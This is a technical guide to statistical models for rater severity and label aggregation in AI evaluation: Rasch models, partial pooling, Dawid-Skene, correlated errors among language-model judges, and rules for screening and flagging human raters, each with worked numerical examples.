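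Software chooses the values that make the observed ratings most probable, but the ratings alone don't determine where zero is. Raising every θ and every ρ by 1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The developer therefore has to add identification constraints, for example by requiring the severities to sum to zero, and doing the same for the difficulties and for the thresholds. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* constrains the difficulties and thresholds in this way but not the severities, and fixes the scale by assuming that the writers' abilities are normally distributed. If the severities sum to zero, a rater with a severity of 0 is average for this pool, which may itself be harsh.

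Requiring severities to sum to zero can't replace shared items. In the example without items 2 and 3, this constraint on A's and B's severities still leaves the difference between them unknown. A model with random effects for both items and raters will still return an answer. If the item variance is 1, the rater variance 0.25 and the noise variance 1, it attributes 0.44 of the one-point gap to the items, 0.11 to the raters and the rest to noise. That split comes entirely from the assumption that the two raters are random draws from one population and the two items are random draws from another. Developers should check that the raters are linked before fitting the model, because the output may not show that they aren't.

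The direction of the scale can also cause mistakes. If a high score means more harm, the formula gives the largest ρ to the rater who reports the least harm. In Niu and colleagues' analysis of DICES conversations, the rater they call most severe found almost no harm and was therefore the most lenient in the usual sense. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which studies language models as raters of hate speech, uses the same reversed sign. Developers can avoid this problem by reversing the scores on a harm scale before fitting the model.

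### Checking the fit

A severity estimate is useful only if the rater behaves roughly as the model predicts. For each rating, the standardised residual is

z = (observed score − expected score) / standard deviation expected by the model

*Outfit* is the average of z² over a rater's ratings. *Infit* is a weighted average that gives less weight to items whose scores the model predicts with near certainty, so one very unexpected rating affects it less. Both should be close to 1. A rater with an infit of 2 is much more erratic than the model predicts, and one with an infit of 0.4 is unusually predictable and may be giving nearly everything the same score. Niu and colleagues cite 0.5 to 1.5 as a common acceptable range and 0.7 to 1.3 for high-stakes uses, and warn against applying either rigidly.

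The five DICES raters in the analysis had infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, so each was reasonably consistent. "Unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked as a two-point scale of "no" and "yes".

Raters can fit the model well even when the questions measure more than one thing. Niu and colleagues conclude that their six questions do measure more than one thing, but one piece of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. The strongest pattern left in the residuals had an eigenvalue of about 1.6, below the limit of 2 given in the paper's own tutorial. A separate factor analysis supports their conclusion better, but both analyses include the overall safety label, which DICES derived from the other answers. A single "yes" therefore counts twice, which distorts the fit and makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

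When ratings fit the model poorly, a developer can either investigate the badly fitting raters or questions, and perhaps remove them, or extend the model until it describes how people actually rate. The first approach follows the Rasch tradition, which, according to *Rating the Raters*, requires the data to fit the model rather than the other way round. It suits raters who are applying a written policy, because a badly fitting rater may have misunderstood the policy. But if the raters are a sample of a population, it could remove people merely for having an unusual idea of harm.

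### Partial pooling

A new rater who scores four items 0.8 points below what others would give may be harsh, or may have been unlucky. Partial pooling pulls the raw estimate towards the group average of zero:

pooled severity = weight × raw severity, where weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance between raters' true severities and is unrelated to the thresholds τ_k. V is the error variance of the raw estimate. If we know the items' quality well from other ratings, V is the residual variance divided by the rater's number of ratings. Suppose τ² is 0.25 and the residual variance is 1. After 4 ratings, V is 0.25 and the weight is 0.5, so a raw estimate of 0.8 shrinks to 0.40. After 25 ratings, V is 0.04 and the weight is 0.86, so the same raw estimate shrinks only to 0.69.

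The last three columns below give the average squared error in severity that remains if the developer makes no adjustment, subtracts the raw estimate, or subtracts the pooled estimate.

| Ratings | Weight | 0.8 becomes | No adjustment | Raw estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
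| 100 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Full adjustment is four times worse than no adjustment when each rater has given one rating, and it makes no difference on average when each has given four. Many crowdwork projects have a long tail of people who rate only a few items each, and pooling matters a lot for them.

Mixed models with random rater effects pool automatically. The Rasch formula above doesn't, unless the developer also gives the severities a common distribution.

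Pooling undercorrects unusual raters. A rater who is two points too harsh will, after four ratings, be corrected by only one point on average. The weight also depends on τ², which a small team can't estimate well. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, think it is difficult to learn about a population of raters from a panel of about five, so for such panels they recommend setting a separate prior for each rater's parameters.

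### The reanalysis of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The data contained 6,312 ratings of 19 "systems", including human-written summaries and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

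For the 371 summaries that at least two raters had scored, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores, since most raters rarely used the lower end of the scale. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were lenient with nearly every system, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe.

Adjusting for rater severity changed the ranking of the systems considerably. T5, a large model trained without human feedback, had the highest raw average of any model, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of news and then one trained on human preferences. The Rasch estimates placed that third model and a smaller one, also trained on human preferences, above every other model and above the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading because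 some systems were scored by lenient raters and others by harsh ones.

The study doesn't establish this, because it fitted a separate model to each system and reports no step that puts the 19 fits on one scale. Each fit therefore has its own zero. If each fit sets the average severity of its raters to zero, a harsh group of raters lowers the estimated quality of a system's summaries. For example, if systems X and Y are equally good but X's raters are all one logit harsher than Y's, both groups of raters average zero in their own fits and X comes out one logit worse, which is the error the adjustment was supposed to remove. If each fit instead sets the average quality of the summaries to zero, every system averages about zero however good it is. Within one fit, the model can still correct for differences between that system's raters.

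The paper warns against comparing its Rasch estimates numerically with the raw averages, but it does not warn against comparing Rasch estimates from different systems. Comparing the severities of the human and AI raters in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) would raise the same problem unless something anchors the two scales, because that paper fits a separate model to each group.

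There are two further reasons to doubt that severity explains the new ranking. First, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a model with no rater terms, and the third-placed system already ranked second in that model, so changing from points to logits was enough to produce part of the change. Second, they report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, each rater's severity would affect all the systems about equally and largely cancel out when the raw averages are compared. There is some doubt about this description, though, because 19 summaries of each of the paper's 639 articles would need over 12,000 ratings, about twice as many as there were.

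Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a single model with a term for each system, but could not estimate it because of "identification issues". One likely cause is that each summary belongs to only one system, so a good system and a set of good summaries would look the same in the data. A developer can avoid the problem by fitting all the summaries together, with one severity per rater and no system term, then averaging the summaries' θ for each system. This still assumes that each rater is about equally severe with every system, but the separate fits suggest that some weren't.

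The finding that certain raters are severe is more convincing than the ranking, because each fit compares raters on the same system's summaries, and raters 4, 10 and 12 came out as severe in most fits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept.

### Threshold spacing and centrality

This version of the model also gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can be used to estimate centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. The paper contradicts itself about which pattern of thresholds indicates centrality. One passage links it to thresholds that lie close together, and the next links it to a large standard deviation of the thresholds, which means they lie far apart.

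The second statement is correct because a threshold is the point where two neighbouring scores are equally likely. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale gives the top score only to extremely good responses and the bottom score only to extremely bad ones, so the outer thresholds are far apart. In the three-point example above, a rater with thresholds of −1 and 1 gives the middling response the middle score 47% of the time, compared with 87% for a rater with thresholds of −3 and 3.

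Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish correctly interpret rater 10's very large spread for many systems as a sign of a central rater. The adjustment then counts a 7 from rater 10 as stronger evidence of quality than a 7 from a rater who gives 7s often.

Centrality is harder to estimate than severity. Every rating helps estimate severity, but only ratings near the bottom of the scale help estimate the lowest thresholds. If a rater gave two 1s in a hundred ratings, the estimate of the first threshold depends on those two, and a large spread between thresholds may be noise. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that many of their estimates come from small samples. A developer with few low scores could use the same thresholds for all raters or merge the rarely used scores. Common thresholds are usually the better choice, because merging 1, 2 and 3 on a safety scale would hide the difference between a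 bad response and a disastrous one.

### Severity that depends on the topic, the item or the day

The standard model gives each rater one severity for all topics and dates, which would not suit the interview reviewers described earlier. They differed by 1.40 standard deviations on delays but only 0.13 on structure. If a developer used the midpoint, 0.77, to adjust scores on both topics, about half of the difference on delays would remain, and the difference on structure would reverse direction and become nearly five times as large.

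A developer can estimate a separate severity for each rater and topic, but each estimate then uses fewer ratings. A rater with 25 ratings spread evenly over five topics has only five for each, so pooling matters more, and it makes sense to pull each topic's severity towards that rater's average.

In Mignemi and colleagues' model, the point at which a rater moves from one score to the next can depend on the rater's severity on the criterion being scored, the rater's severity towards the item, and the item the rater saw just before. The model also allows raters to differ in consistency and the whole group to get better or worse at telling items apart during a session.

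The model was tested on ratings of 58 odours by 100 people. Each person smelled ten odours and rated them for pleasantness, warmth, familiarity and edibility. The comparison between models used WAIC, an estimate of how well a model predicts new data. Lower values are better.

| Model | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Raters differ in severity and consistency | 11,159 |
| Severity and difficulty can also vary from odour to odour | 9,660 |
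| Order effects added | 9,646 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from letting severity and difficulty vary by odour, and very little came from order. Some of the improvement may reflect a halo effect rather than severity. A person who likes a smell will probably rate it as pleasant, familiar and edible, and the extended model can account for this because it links the scores one person gives one odour. A model that treats those scores as independent evidence will produce overconfident estimates. The same could happen when a red-team grader answers ten questions about one transcript.

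Some people's scores seemed to depend strongly on the previous odour, but the ranges for these effects included zero, which is unsurprising when each person rated only ten odours. The group as a whole got better at telling odours apart, and the estimated factor for this rose from about 0.86 at the first odour to 1.10 around the eighth. If safety raters also need time to settle in, a few practice items at the start of a session would be a simple remedy.

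Rating odours differs from rating safety transcripts, and liking a smell is a preference rather than an error. When a statistical model attributes a low score to one rater's severity towards one item, it removes that person's opinion of the item from the estimate. This defeats the purpose if the developer wants to measure that opinion.

Measuring drift in a rater's severity requires an estimate for each period. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, points out that earlier models estimated each period independently, which wastes information because a rater's severity in one period is usually close to their severity in the previous one. Uto's model makes each period's severity depend on the previous period's.

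This method resembles partial pooling, but it pulls the estimate toward the rater's own recent severity instead of the group average. Suppose that a rater's severity last week was 0.5, known almost exactly, and that weekly changes have a variance of 0.04. This week, ten ratings give a raw severity of 1.1 with an error variance of 0.1. The weight on the new evidence is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.1) = 0.29, and the estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.6 = 0.67. If the raw figure stays at 1.1 for several weeks, the estimate will move close to 1.1. After a sudden change, such as a new policy that all raters read on Monday, the model will adjust too slowly, and the developer should estimate severity afresh from that date.

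To detect drift that all the raters share, the developer needs them to score some old items again without knowing that they are old.

### Item response models on AI data

The Rasch model belongs to item response theory, a family of models that testing companies developed for exams with thousands of candidates and perhaps fifty questions, whereas AI evaluations often have a few dozen systems and thousands of questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting such models, using simulations based on six well-known benchmarks under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions when there were few systems or when the systems' abilities weren't normally distributed.

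*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies these models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and reports a more encouraging result, that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict a language model's performance. This doesn't contradict the warning about small sets, because the data came from 192 language models, far more than most developers compare. Predicting a total score is also easier than estimating each question's properties correctly.

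Both studies concern benchmarks that AI systems answer, whereas rater models concern responses that people score, but the lesson about sample size carries over with some changes. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds that adding questions improves the estimates of the models' abilities but barely improves the estimates of the questions, and that adding models does the reverse. For ratings, this suggests that giving each rater more items will make the severity estimates more precise but leave the quality of any one response about as uncertain as before.

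Severity is also hard to estimate when harm is rare. A rater who marked all 200 responses safe has no finite severity estimate under the basic Rasch model, because lowering the rater's severity always makes those ratings more probable. Partial pooling keeps the estimate finite, but its size depends largely on the assumed spread of severities among raters.

More flexible models also change how much each rating counts. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two systems with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on questions that the model weights differently. A rater model that allows for differences in consistency gives more weight to consistent raters. Two responses that receive the same set of scores from the same three people can then get different quality estimates, depending on who gave which score. A developer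 who wants each person's view to count equally should avoid such a model, or at least also report the equally weighted result.

Before relying on any of these models, a developer can test it on simulated ratings. The simulation should keep the real assignment of raters to items, give each rater a known severity and each system a known quality, and generate scores from these values. If the model can't recover the known ranking of the systems from the simulated scores, it is unlikely to recover the true ranking from real ones. The developer should also simulate some data that break the model's assumptions, for instance by letting severity depend on the topic, because a model will usually do well on data that fit its assumptions.

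## Estimating error rates when labels are categories

A single severity figure is less useful for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" than for scores, because a rater can both miss unsafe responses and flag safe ones. If 20% of responses are unsafe, a rater who flags exactly those is about as severe as one who flags a random 20%, but the random flags give no information about which responses are unsafe.

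These raters differ in *sensitivity*, the share of truly unsafe items that a rater labels unsafe, and *specificity*, the share of truly safe items that a rater labels safe. Both are 1 for the perceptive rater. The random rater has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.8.

Anyone who knows the true classes can calculate these error rates by counting. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them when the true classes are unknown. They were studying errors in patients' records, but developers now use the method to combine labels from crowd workers.

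### The Dawid-Skene model

In this model, every item has one true class, which nobody observes, and every rater has a table of error rates. Rater A's table might be:

| True class | A says "unsafe" | A says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90% (sensitivity) | 10% |
| Safe | 5% | 95% (specificity) |

Suppose that 20% of all responses are unsafe, and that raters B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7. A labels a response unsafe, while B and C label it safe. For each class, the model multiplies the class's share of all responses by the probability of getting these three labels:

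unsafe: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288

safe: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

probability of unsafe = 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0196) ≈ 0.60

The response is probably unsafe, although the majority said "safe". A rarely raises a false alarm, so A's flag multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 18 (0.9 / 0.05). Each "safe" from B and C multiplies them by 0.57 (0.4 / 0.7). The result depends heavily on A's specificity. If it were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the probability of "unsafe" would be 0.42, and the model's more probable label would be "safe", matching the majority.

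### The estimation loop

The error rates were given in the example, but in practice the developer has to estimate them from the same labels, using an iterative method called expectation-maximisation (EM).

1. Give each item a starting label, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as true, and count how often each rater matched them. This gives a first estimate of every rater's error rates and of the share of unsafe items.
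3. Use these estimates to calculate each item's probability of being unsafe, as in the example above.
4. Estimate the error rates again from the probabilities. An item with a probability of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of an unsafe item and 0.4 of a safe one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose A, B and C all label a very large batch of responses at the error rates given above. The loop then runs as follows.

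| Round | A: sensitivity, specificity | B and C: sensitivity, specificity | Probability of unsafe when only A flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, 0.94 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.92 | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.69, 0.92 | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Settled | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.60 |

The loop starts by treating the majority vote as the truth, and B and C can outvote A, so after one round A seems to miss more harm than B or C. The estimated error rates then move towards their true values. Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure", and a developer who stopped after six rounds would still label the response safe. Once the estimates settle, the model labels 94% of responses correctly, compared with 87% for the majority vote. Its labels match A's because B and C together never outweigh A.

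The loop can also settle on an answer that swaps the two classes and treats good raters as bad ones. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in models of this kind, such an answer can fit the labels as well as the right one. Starting from the majority vote normally prevents the swap, if most of the labels are right.

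### What the model assumes

The model assumes that each item has one true class, so it suits labeling under a written policy better than questions on which people legitimately differ. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that such models can underrate people who hold valid minority views. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) note in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that even when an item has a true class, the inferred label is only a proxy for it.

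It also assumes that raters' errors are independent once we know the true class. If a response is unsafe and rater A misses it, rater B should be no more likely to miss it than to miss any other unsafe response.

Finally, the raters' items must overlap enough. When two raters label the same responses, their labels form a two-by-two table with three free proportions, but the model has five unknowns (the share of unsafe responses and two error rates for each rater), so many solutions fit the table equally well. With three raters, there are seven free proportions, just enough for the seven unknowns.

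### Two raters with the same blind spot

Suppose three other raters, D, E and F, label 1,000 responses. D and E don't recognise certain coded slurs, but F does.

| Responses | Number | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 800 | safe | safe | safe |
| Openly abusive | 100 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Coded slurs | 100 | safe | safe | unsafe |

F is right every time, but the loop starts from the majority vote, which labels the coded slurs safe. D and E then appear perfect, while F appears to have flagged 100 of 900 safe responses, a specificity of 0.89. With these error rates, a response that D and E both call safe can't be unsafe, so the loop stops after one round. It estimates an unsafe rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%, and it rates F, the only rater who recognises the slurs, as the worst of the three.

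This wrong answer fits the labels perfectly, so no test of fit can detect the error, and more responses of the same kind won't help. The true explanation fits worse. If D and E each caught half of the 200 unsafe responses independently, they would have disagreed on about 100 of them, but they never disagreed on any because they always missed the same ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found shared errors on a large scale among automated graders. Nine language models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and Dawid-Skene 70.7%. On another, Dawid-Skene was slightly better (89.5% against 88.7%). If k raters' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth roughly

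k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between four and six independent votes. This may be too high, because the estimate draws labels separately for each item and so doesn't capture mistakes that one person repeats across many items. Human raters who learned from the same guidelines, or who all speak the same dialect, could share errors too.

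A model can allow for shared errors if there are enough raters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of raters that describes how strongly their labels depend on each other. With six automated graders labelling toxic comments, accuracy was 69% for an unweighted vote, 72% for a weighted vote that assumes independence, and 79% for the most flexible of the new models. This approach couldn't help with F, because Dawid-Skene already uses all seven proportions that three raters provide. Another method, *JABER* (2026), tracks two explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates both as new judgements arrive.

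### Hierarchical versions and item difficulty

The plain model can also estimate extreme error rates for raters who label only a few items. If a rater has seen two unsafe responses and flagged both, the model estimates a sensitivity of 1. Any response that this rater labels safe then has zero estimated probability of being unsafe, regardless of the other raters' labels. Hierarchical versions of Dawid-Skene avoid this by partial pooling, which pulls each rater's estimated error rates toward the group average. If the group's average sensitivity is 0.7 and the model gives that average the weight of ten ratings, the rater's estimate becomes (7 + 2) / (10 + 2) = 0.75.

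More categories make the shortage of data worse. With ten categories of harm, each rater's table has 90 numbers to estimate. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, and describes a simpler version with one accuracy figure per rater. That version needs far less data, but it doesn't show whether a rater misses harm or raises false alarms.

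Item difficulty also breaks the independence assumption, because a confusing response makes all the raters more likely to err. GLAD, a well-known extension of Dawid-Skene, uses

probability of a correct label = σ(ability × ease)

where σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model and ease is always positive. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when ease is 1 and 62% of the time when it is 0.25. On the hardest items, a competent rater does no better than a coin toss, but never worse. GLAD therefore can't describe a coded slur that fools most competent raters. Models in the Rasch tradition use σ(ability − difficulty) instead, so the same rater would be right only 27% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 3. Such a model can represent misleading items, but it still has to work out which items they are from the raters' labels.

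*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) combines pooling, item difficulty, and separate sensitivity and specificity for each rater. It also assumes that no rater does worse than chance, which removes the mirror-image solution. The paper tests seven models on about 4,000 dental X-rays labelled by five dentists and about 3,000 sentence pairs labelled by nearly 200 crowd workers. Dawid-Skene predicted divided votes on too many items. The best model on both datasets added difficulty and *discrimination*, how sharply an item separates able raters from weak ones. Also allowing for lucky guesses didn't help.

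Han and colleagues measured how well each model reproduced and predicted the ratings, not how often it found the true class. The example of D, E and F shows why a good fit alone is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

### Results on data with known answers

Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets whose answers experts had confirmed. The table gives F1 scores, with the datasets ordered by how much rater accuracy varied. The last column is for a model that combines error tables, item difficulty and pooling.

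| Dataset | Labels per item | Standard deviation of raters' accuracy (points) | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10H (small photos) | 51 | 5.7 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR10N (small photos) | 3 | 6.2 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 10 | 12.4 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.931 |
| Dopanim (lookalike animals) | 5 | 14.6 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
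| SentimentPolarity (film reviews) | 6 | 17.2 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| MusicGenres (songs) | 4 | 24.4 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.786 |

Dawid-Skene beat the vote by the most where raters differed most in accuracy. It gained nearly eight points on the songs, but showed no gain or a slight loss on the small photos. The gain on the sentence pairs could be chance. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because weighting raters doesn't help if they are all equally good. Using any of the more elaborate models instead of the vote made more difference than which one was used. Error tables were most useful for the lookalike animals, where raters tend to confuse particular pairs of species.

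None of these datasets concerns safety, and all of them have correct answers. Safety raters may well miss harm more often than they raise false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation suggesting that Dawid-Skene is especially helpful in such cases. With raters who more often missed positives, it beat the vote by 8.7 to 10.8 points, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 points in a version of the simulation that only left out hostile raters. A vote weighted by each rater's overall accuracy barely improved on the plain vote. But the simulated raters erred independently, so these gains are close to a best case.

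Dawid-Skene can also do worse than majority vote when raters specialise. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of items where the model gives most of the weight to raters who are expert in only one type, then mislabels the other. A team that pools labels for threats and for chemical weapons could have this problem. Fitting the model separately to each topic would avoid it, if there are enough labels for each.

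### A few expert-labelled items

Expert labels give the model information that doesn't come from the raters. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, holds its expert labels fixed throughout the loop and starts each rater's error table from that rater's mistakes on the expert-labelled items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses 400 human-labelled items to set the starting error rates for two automated graders. With only two graders, their labels alone can't determine the error rates, so the result depends on those starting values and on the prior assumptions.

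Adding a few expert labels to the loop may not correct a shared blind spot. Suppose experts label a random 50 of the 1,000 responses in the coded-slur example and find 40 safe, 5 openly abusive and 5 with coded slurs. If the developer holds these labels fixed and starts the loop from the majority vote, the estimated sensitivity of D and E falls only from 1 to 0.95. The other 95 responses with coded slurs still have an estimated probability of being unsafe of about 0.3%, because the 950 responses without expert labels outweigh the 50 with them.

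Counting errors on the expert-labelled items alone works much better. D and E each caught 5 of the 10 unsafe responses, so their sensitivity is 0.5, and F caught all 10. If we set each rater's specificity to 0.98, a response flagged only by F has a 0.76 probability of being unsafe. The developer should then keep these error rates fixed, because if the loop revises them, that probability drops to 0.18 within three more rounds.

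Ten unsafe items give only a rough estimate of a rater's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the standard error is 0.16, compared with 0.05 for 100 unsafe items. Experts should therefore label extra items that are likely to be unsafe, but the sample must also include responses that no rater flagged. Otherwise, the experts never see the harms that everyone missed, and all the raters look more sensitive than they are.

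### When the majority vote is enough

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) says that majority voting can work well when most raters are accurate and about equally so. The photo datasets support this, and a developer with such raters gains little from a more complicated model. Majority voting is also reasonable when each rater has labelled too few items to estimate their error rates, although a hierarchical model may still help.

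When harm is rare, the majority label can be improbable even if the raters are equally good. Suppose that 2% of responses are unsafe and that three raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. If two of them flag a response and the third doesn't, the majority label is "unsafe", but the probability that the response is unsafe is only 0.16. A developer may still want to treat it as unsafe, because missing a dangerous answer can do far more harm than a false alarm. In that case, it is better to choose a probability above which a response counts as unsafe than to follow the majority.

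A developer who is unsure can run both methods and ask experts to check the items on which the methods differ. With A, B and C, that would be about 12% of the responses. Experts should check some of the other items too, because with D, E and F the vote and the model agree on all 1,000 responses and are wrong about 100 of them.

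## Screening, retraining and replacing raters

Developers can use estimates of raters' severity and error rates to correct existing ratings. They can also test raters before they start work, retrain them, or replace them. Any of these steps can change a measured safety rate even if the AI system stays the same.

### Qualification and practice

A qualification test gives applicants items with agreed answers and admits those who reach a pass mark. It detects people who haven't understood the instructions, but a short test doesn't reliably separate more accurate applicants from less accurate ones. With 20 items and a pass mark of 18, it rejects 32% of applicants who are right 90% of the time and admits 21% of those who are right only 80% of the time.

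A screening test also can't predict how carefully a rater will work weeks later, and it doesn't guarantee that the raters who pass will agree with each other. In the InstructGPT project, raters who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other slightly less often than raters hired without it.

In practice rounds, raters score some items and then see the official answers under the policy, with reasons. If most raters miss the same item, the instructions are probably unclear, but a single rater who misses many items has probably misread the instructions. If an official answer is wrong, practice won't reveal the mistake and will teach it to every rater. When the ratings are meant to measure a population's views, feedback should cover only how to use the scale, because correcting raters' opinions would change what is being measured.

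### Known answers and hidden repeats

During the project, developers mix in items with known answers, often called attention checks. These catch people who click without reading, but they can miss a temporary lapse. In CIFAR-10H, a public collection of photo labels, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images with 10 attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one of these workers, who passed the checks and was almost perfect for most of the session, but whose accuracy fell in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked this worker and two others by hand as examples of drift, so these cases don't show how common such lapses are.

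If a safety project has one check for every 20 items, a rater who guesses "safe" or "unsafe" on the last 40 items will see about two checks and have a one-in-four chance of passing both.

Preference tasks have few known answers, because two careful people may prefer different responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes checking whether raters make the same choice when they see the same pair again. The paper models a careless rater as someone who chooses at random on some of the pairs.

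Suppose a careful rater agrees with an expert on 75% of pairs and repeats their own choice 90% of the time. A similar rater who answers at random 30% of the time would agree with the expert on 67.5% of pairs and repeat their own choice about 70% of the time. The two raters differ by 7.5 points on agreement with the expert and by about 20 points on repeats, so 20 hidden repeats would distinguish them better than 100 comparisons with the expert.

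Repeating items can expose raters who score inconsistently. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. Repeats can't detect a rater who is consistently wrong, such as someone who always picks the longer response without reading either.

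### Rules for flagging raters

A large project needs a rule for deciding whose work to examine. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe a rule from the psychometric literature that flags raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th, with separate flags for severity and centrality. They suggest using the flags to choose raters for retraining.

A percentile is a position within a group, so this rule always flags someone, however similar the raters are. In a team of 15, like the one that scored OpenAI's summaries, it would normally flag both the strictest and the most lenient rater, even if they differed by a hundredth of a point. With centrality included, it could flag four of the 15. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish picked out rater 10 on that team from a plot, without applying this rule.

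Two other rules are based on how far each rater's severity is from the team's median. Suppose 40 raters have each given 25 ratings, so each severity estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points. The table compares a team of equally strict raters with one in which ten raters are one point harsher than the other thirty.

| Rule | Flagged if all 40 are equally strict | Flagged among the ten harsh raters | Flagged among the other thirty |
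|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the 2.5th–97.5th percentiles | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 2 standard errors from the median | about 2 | about 10 | about 2 |
| More than 0.5 points from the median | about 0.5 | about 10 | about 0.7 |

The percentile rule misses nine of the ten harsh raters. The standard-error rule works here but becomes too sensitive as ratings accumulate. After 10,000 ratings the standard error is 0.01, so the rule would flag a rater for being 0.03 points too harsh. The half-point rule is unreliable when there are few ratings. After four ratings each, it would flag about a third of raters even if all were equally strict. A sensible rule would require both a difference large enough to matter and an estimate precise enough to support it. The percentile rule is still useful for deciding whose work to review first when reviewers have little time.

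The developer also needs to justify the cut-off for hidden repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring how much attentive raters vary on clear cases, then setting the cut-off 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference. Alternatively, the developer can work out how large a change in a rating would alter the training label and set the cut-off there.

### Review and retraining

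Ghafouri and colleagues advise reviewing flagged work before excluding anyone. A reviewer can read a sample of the ratings alongside the rater's timing and any written reasons. Mixing in unflagged raters' work without identifying it helps, since a reviewer who expects bad work will probably find some.

If the review finds a misunderstanding, retraining may fix it, but its effect is easy to overestimate. Flagged raters tend to look better afterwards even if the retraining did nothing, because they were flagged partly through bad luck. In the earlier partial pooling example, a rater with a raw severity of 0.8 after four ratings had a pooled estimate of 0.40, so we should expect this rater's next batch to be about 0.40 points too harsh even without retraining. To measure the effect of retraining, a developer with enough flagged raters can retrain a random half first and compare the two halves.

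Retraining that works changes the rater's severity. A statistical model should therefore treat the person as a new rater from that date.

### The exclusions from DICES-350

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters after all the work was done. Their two examples of low-quality work are finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. The median time per conversation was 120 seconds, and they calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third and a quarter of that. They combined these figures with a qualitative review and made the decisions by hand, without publishing a cut-off.

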